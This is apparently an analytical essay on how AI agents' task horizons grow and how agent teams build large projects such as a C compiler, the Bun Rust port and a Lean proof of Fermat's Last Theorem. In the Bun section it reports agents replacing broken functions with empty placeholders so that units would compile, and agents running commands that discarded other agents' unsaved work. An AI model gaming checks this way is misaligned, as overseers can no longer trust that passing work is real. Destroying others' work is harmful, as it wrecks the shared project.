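Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed difficulty by making tasks whose steps are all alike. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

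Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by the fifteenth turn. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, so the hazard rose.

Part of the cause was the growing length of the text. To look for other causes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors. Larger models did better with long histories, but errors in the history still hurt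 their performance.

Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions did equally well on turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. With a required success rate of 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432 numbers and GPT-5 could add up 2,176. If GPT-5 was equally likely to make an error at every step, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. All these models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the counts are well out of date.

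The hazard can still rise when a model uses reasoning. To test whether early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, a starting number and two lists of coefficients. The model had to multiply and add through 24 or 48 steps. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions.

In the pilot, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The loss was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which was about 32 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the task had 96 steps. The biggest single cause was the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

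This matters for large programs because a long project often gives an agent more to read from the start. Its early steps could then be harder than the same steps in a small project. If so, difficulty for agents would rise faster with project size than human effort does. But Zhao tested two small models on arithmetic, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a leading agent on real software.

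### How often agents recover

Both sets of experiments counted one wrong step as a failure, even if the model could have fixed it later. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had the chance to fix their errors. They collected 1,259 records of agents using desktop programs and websites, and identified 1,403 errors, such as typing into the wrong field. The agents recovered without help from 55% of errors in the computer-use tasks and 33% in the web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, although one took 78.

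On tasks where all three of the computer-use agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%. In *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to recover from errors, the much smaller Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps.

If only unfixed errors can ruin a task, raising an agent's recovery rate from 44% to 64% cuts the hazard by 37%. If the hazard is constant throughout the task, this makes the horizon 1.6 times longer, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The gains increase as recovery approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, and going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five.

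Recovery lowers the hazard, but the hazard falls during a task only if agents get better at recovering as they work. Duan and colleagues found some sign of this. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of later errors of other types. They suggest the agent reuses what worked. However, an error the agent has already fixed once is probably of an easily fixed type, so this comparison has the same problem as the Weibull fits.

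Comparing models is difficult for a similar reason. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its own errors and a much more accurate model corrected only 17%. The more accurate model may have had harder errors to correct. Duan's team at least compared agents on the same tasks, though the agents still made different errors.

Their results on whole tasks support Ord's original picture of subtasks that must all succeed. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none. Fixing only some of the mistakes was apparently no better than fixing none of them. (Since a fifth of tasks succeeded anyway, some unfixed errors must have been harmless.)

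### Projects that take months

The models' predictions differ widely for an agent that works on a long project without outside checks. The table assumes a horizon of one 40-hour week, about that of the best public agents, and counts a year as 50 weeks. The last column uses METR's logistic curve, with the 80% horizon set to a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Project length | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
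|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| Twelve weeks | 0.02% | 5% | 11% |
| One year | About 1 in a quadrillion | 0.07% | 3% |

A constant hazard and a falling one (k = 0.6) give the same date for agents reaching a 50% chance of completing a four-week project. That takes two doublings of the horizon, or about seven months if it continues to double every 3.6 months. An 80% chance takes 13 months with a constant hazard and 17 with a falling one. A 99% chance takes about two and a half years with a constant hazard and more than three and a half with a falling one. So a falling hazard makes agents look better at year-long projects today, but it also delays the date when companies could rely on them for a month's work.

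Few companies would let an agent work for a month without looking at the results, though. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard that gives it a 50% chance of getting through a week's work without failing. If its work were checked only at the end of a four-week project, it would need an average of 16 full attempts, or 320 working days. If it could check its work perfectly at the end of each day and redo any day that went wrong, it would need only about 23. The total work grows in proportion to the project's length with daily checks, but without them the average number of attempts doubles with every extra week, and each attempt also takes longer.

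Checkpoints can also prevent a bad state from affecting later work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly saves the agent's context and working files, so the agent can return to an earlier state and try again knowing what went wrong. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, giving the model the correct halfway value and asking for the second half as a new task brought the error rate back down to that of a short task.

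Real checks miss some failures, and the missed failures accumulate over a long project. The next table shows the chance that the finished project contains no failed days that the checks missed, assuming the same agent, which has an 87% chance of getting each day's work right.

| Share of failed days that the check catches | Four-week project | One-year project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | About 0% |
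| 80% | 56% | 0.07% |
| 95% | 86% | 16% |
| 99% | 97% | 69% |

Catching 95% of failures makes the agent's effective horizon about 19 times longer, or more than four doublings. That is a bigger gain than a year of progress at the current rate would bring. It is also why having good automatic tests matters more for year-long projects than for week-long ones.

If agents really do become less likely to fail as they work on a task, dividing the work has a drawback, because every new agent goes through the risky early period again. With k = 0.6, giving each day of a four-week project to a fresh agent, without checks, would reduce the chance of success from 20% to 0.5%. Good notes might avoid some of this loss. With perfect daily checks, dividing the work would still be worthwhile, because the agents would need about 26 days' worth of work, compared with almost 100 for repeated attempts at the whole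 project.

Retries are much less useful if the agent fails the same tasks every time. If an agent has GPT-5's pattern of results near its horizon, and a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task in the mixed third, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%. If an agent couldn't do a third of all week-long pieces, four in five four-week projects would contain at least one such piece. Developers would have to divide those pieces further, give them to a different model or do them by hand.

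## What measured time horizons show for tasks of days and weeks

Once agents reach tasks of days, each doubling of the time horizon should take longer than the last if long projects are disproportionately hard for agents, and less time if long projects are mostly chains of shorter tasks. The first agents with horizons above three hours on METR's 2026 scale appeared in the second half of 2025, so forecasters have little more than a year of relevant measurements. Doublings haven't slowed so far, but it is hard to tell whether they are still speeding up.

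### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

The usually cited doubling times of about seven, 4.3 and 3.6 months look like steady acceleration when listed in date order. The table adds the other estimates that METR published in January 2026, when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original suite | About 7 months |
| Since 2023 | Original suite | 5.4 months |
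| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 4.3 months |
| Since 2024 | Original suite | 3.6 months |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 update | Suite with longer tasks | About 3.6 months |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from changes to the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 5.4 months to 4.3, even though both estimates cover mostly the same AI systems. After these changes, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 3.6 hours. The trend became steeper because the earlier horizons fell and the later ones rose. METR thought the new tasks were better, but that they probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

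The starting date matters just as much. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was already 2.9 months in January, shorter than the November figure. The tasks changed again in between, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown, but the sequence of seven, 4.3 and 3.6 months isn't good evidence of continuing acceleration either.

It is much clearer that the old seven-month trend no longer holds. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. By November, the best public agents had reached about a work week, or 40 hours, which Cotra had thought unlikely by the end of the year.

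*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post written after the January update, estimated that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

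Some predictions of faster growth also failed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

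### METR's longer tasks

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best agents couldn't do. None of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so a 40-hour horizon would have been an extrapolation. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a suite with much longer tasks. The paper's title describes AI capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Faisal, citing a report in The Information, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish tasks of about a work week.

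METR estimated how long the added tasks would take people. Timing them would be very expensive, because three attempts at a month-long task would take about 500 hours of skilled labour, and some would fail. Most of METR's earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, but a fourfold error equals two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current rate.

Errors in estimating individual tasks partly cancel when there are many tasks, but a shared bias doesn't. If METR's staff tend to guess that long tasks take people twice as long as they really do, the leading agents have a horizon of half a week. At least for the longest tasks, guessing too high is more likely than guessing too low, because the largest estimates in any uncertain set are disproportionately ones that were too high.

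The update also included open-ended tasks that need judgment, and agents did much worse on them. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed this kind of test and wasn't surprised by the results.

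These tasks are closer to the vague goals that sceptics worry about than anything in the older suites is. But when every attempt fails, the results give only an upper limit on the agent's horizon for that kind of work, so they can't show whether the horizon is doubling every four months or not growing at all. Measuring a trend would require easier judgment tasks, on which some agents succeed and others fail.

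### How analysis choices move the latest horizons

Two agents can have the same results on nearly every task and still get quite different time horizons. In its March 2026 research note, METR tested how much its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on the method of analysis. The standard method gave almost exactly 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
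| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for random errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, but possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |

In the second row, oddly, an agent with better results gets a shorter 50% horizon. Under METR's two-parameter success curve, an agent with a long horizon should almost never fail a very short task, but real agents occasionally do. Those failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Removing them makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

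Most of the difference in the first row came from five public machine-learning research tasks, in which the agent tries to improve some measurable result. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores were probably genuine and that a few tasks can shift a horizon by hours.

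Most of these changes lower the horizon, but accounting for the failed human attempts that METR omitted raises it. The increase was 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's November robustness check, where including the uncertainty in human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

None of this greatly affects the doubling time, because the horizons have grown so much. In the 35 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 30% lower and GPT-4's were unchanged, there would have been 7.2 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. This is in line with ErnestScribbler's full analysis.

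A bias that grows with task length would distort the results more. If METR gave its hardest tasks to unusually good engineers, who worked twice as fast as the people it timed on short tasks, typical people would need twice as long as METR recorded for the hard tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be 24 hours, and the doubling time would fall to four months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for this.

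### A change of slope or a continuing curve

A sudden switch to faster exponential growth and a gradual, continuing speed-up can look very similar for several years. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted the data for AI models released before then better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date). In February 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

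A rough calculation shows why. Three possible paths start at GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and reach 40 hours in September 2026. In the first, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months throughout. In the second, it doubles every seven months until the start of 2024 and every four months after that. In the third, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before (8% is the AI Futures Project's median value of d), so the doubling time shrinks from 6.2 months to 3.1. The table compares the horizons on these paths, in hours, with METR's estimates for agents released between those dates.

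| Agent | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Steady growth | One change of slope | Continuing speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.7 (1.0–2.8) | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 (2.8–12) | 8.9 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 (5.3–66) | 12.9 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

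Steady growth since 2023 misses the intervals for the first two agents, while the other two paths pass through every interval. The continuing speed-up is closer for three of the five agents than the path whose slope changes at a chosen date, but this is weak evidence because a different date could be chosen. Moving the change to the start of 2025 also gives a path that passes through every interval.

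The two remaining projections diverge quickly after 2026. By September 2027, the one with a single change of slope reaches about two months of human work, and the one that keeps speeding up reaches nearly eight. This fourfold difference is larger than METR's usual error bars, so another year of measurements might show which projection is right, provided METR can find eight-month tasks and estimate how long people take to complete them.

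Until then, other benchmarks offer indirect evidence. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, mostly concerned with programming and mathematics. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models have no access to external tools. (There was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a modest change.)

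This pattern supports Kokotajlo's explanation that growth sped up because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers. He expected the boost to be temporary, so growth need not keep accelerating. The evidence therefore slightly favours a single change in the growth rate over continuing acceleration, though AI's contribution to AI research could cause continuing acceleration later.

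### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

Multiplying task length by the same factor on METR's chart doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026 that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, though it rises steadily outside that range.

They estimated a separate difficulty for each of METR's 228 tasks, mainly from which of 26 AI systems failed it. They then related difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take, using a *spline*, a flexible curve that here was never allowed to go down. All 26 systems shared the same curve.

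On the flat stretch, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts its difficulty. An agent that succeeds on half of two-minute tasks will succeed on almost half of 30-minute tasks too, so a small improvement is enough to move its 50% point from one end of the stretch to the other. Nguyen and Fithian compared an AI system with a four-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon and found that their chances of success differed little on tasks of any length. The nearly fourfold difference in horizon therefore reflected only a small difference in ability.

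The reanalysis tested whether the bend was real by dividing the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and predicting results on families left out of the fit. On all 12 measures of accuracy, the flexible curve did better than the straight line that METR's method assumes. Most of the improvement came from systems of roughly the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same success curves, so the reanalysis gives no reason to revise recent horizons.

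The flat stretch probably doesn't explain the faster growth since 2023, even though GPT-4 started inside it. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart has in effect been tracking ability, so when its line gets steeper, ability on these tasks is rising faster.

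Time horizons have also kept growing fast since agents left the flat stretch. They rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 40 hours in September 2026, which is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.5 months. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time up to about 30 hours, so most of those doublings were roughly equal steps in difficulty.

The data don't cover the last part of the increase in time horizons, from 30 hours to a week. If difficulty stays flat as tasks lengthen over that range, recent progress is less impressive than it looks, and if difficulty rises steeply, recent progress is more impressive than it looks.

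### Success rates on delegated research

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on research tasks that its staff had delegated to agents. The agents finished 46% of the tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, METR's curve predicts about 90% success on a three-hour task, far above the 46% for OpenAI's agents. Their result suggests a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours on the work they were given.

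In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that data like these contradict both METR's trend and the forecasts built on it. He used OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. METR hadn't measured many recent models, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. He compared horizons at 80% success.

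| Source of the benchmark or forecast figure | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index scores extrapolated to the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or the benchmark trend predicted. He concluded that forecasters should rely on data from real work now that such data exist.

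The ratios above 100 exaggerate the gap between METR's benchmark and real work. If the best agents have a 50% horizon of about a week and 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, the benchmark's 80% horizon is about eight hours, not 26.7. Eight hours is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's figures for matched models. His *AI 2027* ratios are about three times as high as the matched ones. At current growth rates, that puts the scenario only five or six months ahead of the benchmarks, so most of the gap between the scenario and real work comes from the gap between benchmarks and real work.

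Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Such a lead can't explain the matched comparison, which uses the same models on both sides. He also asks whether the Epoch index is the right measure to convert, and whether some of the delegated tasks were impossible.

### Impossible tasks, context and delegation

Impossible tasks affect an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to find a bug that isn't there. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on possible tasks. The table shows how its measured horizons change when it also gets impossible ones.

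| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 18% | 6.0 hours | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of tasks. A fairly ordinary rate of bad assignments could therefore explain much of Naam's gap. METR's suite has fewer such tasks because METR tries to remove broken ones before using them.

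But impossible tasks alone can't explain the 46% success rate. About half of the delegated tasks would have to be impossible to lower the success rate from 90% to 46%, which seems far too many. Impossible tasks also don't explain slow growth. If their share stays constant, they shorten the measured horizon, but it still doubles at the same rate as the agent's horizon on possible tasks.

Differences in how well people know the code could explain more of the gap. METR times newcomers, and on METR's own software newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. If OpenAI's staff measure tasks by how long they would need, a task they rate at three hours might take METR's contractors 15 to 54 hours. METR's curve then predicts that an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 44% to 70% of the time. The observed 46% is at the low end of that range, so the benchmark and OpenAI's figures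 may be compatible.

This defence of the benchmark also supports much of Naam's argument. By the same conversion, a one-week horizon corresponds to only about two to eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Anyone who reads METR's chart as showing that agents can do a week of a typical engineer's work is overestimating them by a factor of 5 to 18, even before accounting for vague instructions or work that can't be scored automatically.

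Researchers also choose what to delegate, which can bias the figures in either direction. If they keep the hardest tasks for themselves, agents will look better than they would on research as a whole. If they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. This shift to harder tasks could produce the slow growth that Naam found, even if agents were improving as fast as ever. To measure its effect, OpenAI could save a sample of tasks from March and give them to later agents.

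Naam's growth comparison also relies on 80% horizons, which are hard to estimate on both sides of the comparison. METR warned in January that its two-parameter curve doesn't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so an agent that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. In the March note, better-fitting curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would widen Naam's gap.

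OpenAI's figures at two to four hours suggest much faster growth. On METR's curve, a rise in success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of a fixed length corresponds to a 3.4-fold increase in horizon, or 1.8 doublings. If the later figure is from October, that took seven months, or about four months per doubling. This is close to the benchmark's rate, despite the large difference in level. Both results could be right if most of the improvement came before June, or if agents improved less on short tasks than on long ones. OpenAI's data include only two success rates and a changing mix of tasks, so they neither refute the exponential trend nor confirm it for tasks longer than four hours.

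## Large projects built by agents and agent teams

Agents with time horizons of about a week or less have already finished projects that would take people years. They did this by dividing the work into pieces short enough for one agent to complete. These projects are therefore some of the best evidence on Cotra's argument that most long projects are collections of shorter tasks.

### Four large projects

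In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler turns source code into instructions a processor can run, and Carlini wanted one good enough to compile Linux. In May, Jarred Sumner had agents translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many kinds of memory error. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the project, including its false starts.

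GitHub also moved the software that runs its Copilot agents to Rust. Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. In August, Anthropic used dozens of agents to write the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. The proof is in Lean, a language in which software verifies every logical step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again.

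| Project | Size | Time | Cost | Agents and people | Known faults and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines of Rust | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | 16 agents; one researcher wrote the tests and the program that ran the agents | Produces slow code; needs another compiler to start Linux on ordinary PCs; new features often broke old ones |
| Bun | 535,000 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 of Rust | 11 days | About $165,000 | About 64 agents at a time; one engineer planned and monitored the work | 19 known faults that the old version didn't have, all since fixed |
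| GitHub Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000, plus three weeks of the lead engineer's time | Coding agents under one engineer; colleagues reviewed the work and connected it to other software | Nobody read all of the code |
| Fermat proof, original run | 13 million lines of Lean | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens | Dozens of agents; one researcher gave occasional directions | Not yet in a form that Lean's main shared library would accept |
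| Fermat proof, 1,000-agent run | About 1.9 million lines of Lean | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output tokens | 1,000 agents without human direction | Started with 47 results from the original run |

Some of the GitHub figures come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's colleagues did a good deal of the surrounding work, although GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents".

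Most of the evidence about these projects comes from companies that sell the agents. Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic, and GitHub sells Copilot. Companies are also much less likely to write about large projects their agents failed to finish, so these cases show what agents can do, but not how often they succeed.

Line counts are a poor guide to how much the agents achieved. Both Fermat runs proved the same theorem, yet one proof is seven times as long as the other.

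### What COCOMO II predicts for Bun

Bun is the easiest case to compare with human work, because Sumner estimated how long people would have needed. One engineer with a team of agents produced the 535,000 lines of new code in 11 days. For that much code, COCOMO II's formula for an average project gives about 2,950 person-months, or a team averaging 63 people for almost four years.

But Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code well could have done the port in about a year. Those 3 person-years are about one eightieth of COCOMO II's estimate. The agents reduced the human working days needed by a factor of about 5,000 by COCOMO II's estimate and about 70 by Sumner's.

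Most of the difference is probably the cost of working out what Bun should do. Its developers had been doing that since 2021. By the time the agents started, they had a working program to copy and a test suite that makes more than a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without any changes. COCOMO II's figure is for people who start with neither a program nor tests. (The model has separate rules for adapted code, which would give a lower estimate.)

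Sumner's estimate could be too low, since each engineer would have to translate and debug about 700 lines every working day. Even five times his estimate would be only 15 person-years. The 11 days also leave out some of the work. By July, the team had gone through 11 rounds of security review and fixed the faults that users found, but had not yet made Bun's first full release in Rust.

The other projects also had something to copy or check against. Carlini's agents had public test suites and GCC, an established C compiler, while GitHub's agents had the old version of their program. The Fermat agents had a published proof to follow and Lean to check each step.

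An existing program is an incomplete specification, though. Engineer's Codex notes that agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. In Bun, for example, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original program used at least 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Every test passed, but some users' projects were big enough to hit the new limit.

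### Small pieces and good checks

By Sumner's estimate, the Bun port represents about 6,000 hours of human labour, or 150 times a one-week horizon. But the old version had 1,448 files, so the average file represents only about four hours. (METR's contractors would need longer, because Sumner was thinking of engineers who know the code.)

For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Only one agent in four wrote first drafts, which shows that an agent team can have a lot of overhead from quality control, even without coordination.

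The agents could work this way because the old program was already divided into files. Sumner also wanted to split the new version into about 100 units that could compile separately, which was much harder. Some units had circular dependencies, so agents had to decide where the code should go and move it. Fixing those dependencies exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. Even in a port, choosing new boundaries was one of the more troublesome parts of the work.

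Writing the code took very little of the project's time. On 4 May, the first day of commits, agents added nearly 800,000 lines, none of which worked. They spent most of the next ten days getting the pieces to compile, start up and pass the tests. This fits McConnell's view that coding is a small share of the work on large projects, though the timeline shows elapsed time, not effort.

Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for every unit to compile, some agents replaced broken functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours.

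The quality of the checks may explain why the Fermat proof grew so much larger than the compiler. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, so an agent can safely build on a result that another agent proved days before. Carlini's tests for the compiler were good but not perfect, and towards the end, agents frequently broke old features when they added new ones. He set up automatic tests to block such changes, which helped, but he still couldn't get the agents to fix several remaining faults. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

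Each change became harder as the program grew, as the sceptics would expect. But the limit on what the models could build rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three months before Opus 4.6, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. METR estimates that Opus 4.6's time horizon is a little over twice that of Opus 4.5.

### How agents get in each other's way

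Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one big test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

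Carlini solved this by dividing the task. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so agents with different selections could work on different bugs. The agents also had to track down pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. Brooks worried about such interactions between parts, but there were evidently few enough here for the agents to handle.

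Bun's agents started destroying one another's work within two minutes. They shared a single copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded every unsaved change, including other agents' changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies, because giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk.

Early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, says they also duplicated work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and any other agent could look up which pieces were ready to prove. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

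The 1,000-agent run did not use Prove2Me. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. This suggests newer models need less specialised help to coordinate. However, the researchers had given the agents 59 intermediate milestones and a one-sentence outline of the proof. Much of the decomposition was therefore already done, which Cotra thought might take people months on a large project.

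Some of these problems have no real equivalent in human teams. The Fermat researchers ran 100 agents on one machine and had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Brooks worried about the time it takes to train newcomers, and agents have a similar problem. In Carlini's system, each agent started its session with no memory of the project and spent significant time getting oriented, especially once the program was large. An agent can read the notes far faster than a new employee could, but it has to read them every session. The compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, so the agents added an average of about 50 lines per session.

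Good notes therefore matter a great deal, but longer notes aren't necessarily better. OpenAI tried putting all its instructions for agents in one big file, and this failed. It advises giving Codex "a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual".

### Experiments on agent teams

In the case studies, the number of agents changed along with the model, the tools and the task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that vary fewer things at once.

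One experiment compared agents working together with agents working separately on a job that divides easily. A team of 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. The independent agents searched assigned sections of code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

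The team therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core code, the team and the independent agents used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Most of the team's advantage seems to have come from its freedom to choose where to look. The result also shows that coordination needn't add much overhead when agents don't depend on one another's work. The team found flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run.

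Coordination was much harder when agents had to build one program. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents, using five different models, to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents submitted their changes as *pull requests*, which enter the shared program only when somebody merges them. Larger teams merged a smaller fraction of their pull requests, and the fraction fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, teams using these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, mostly because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them.

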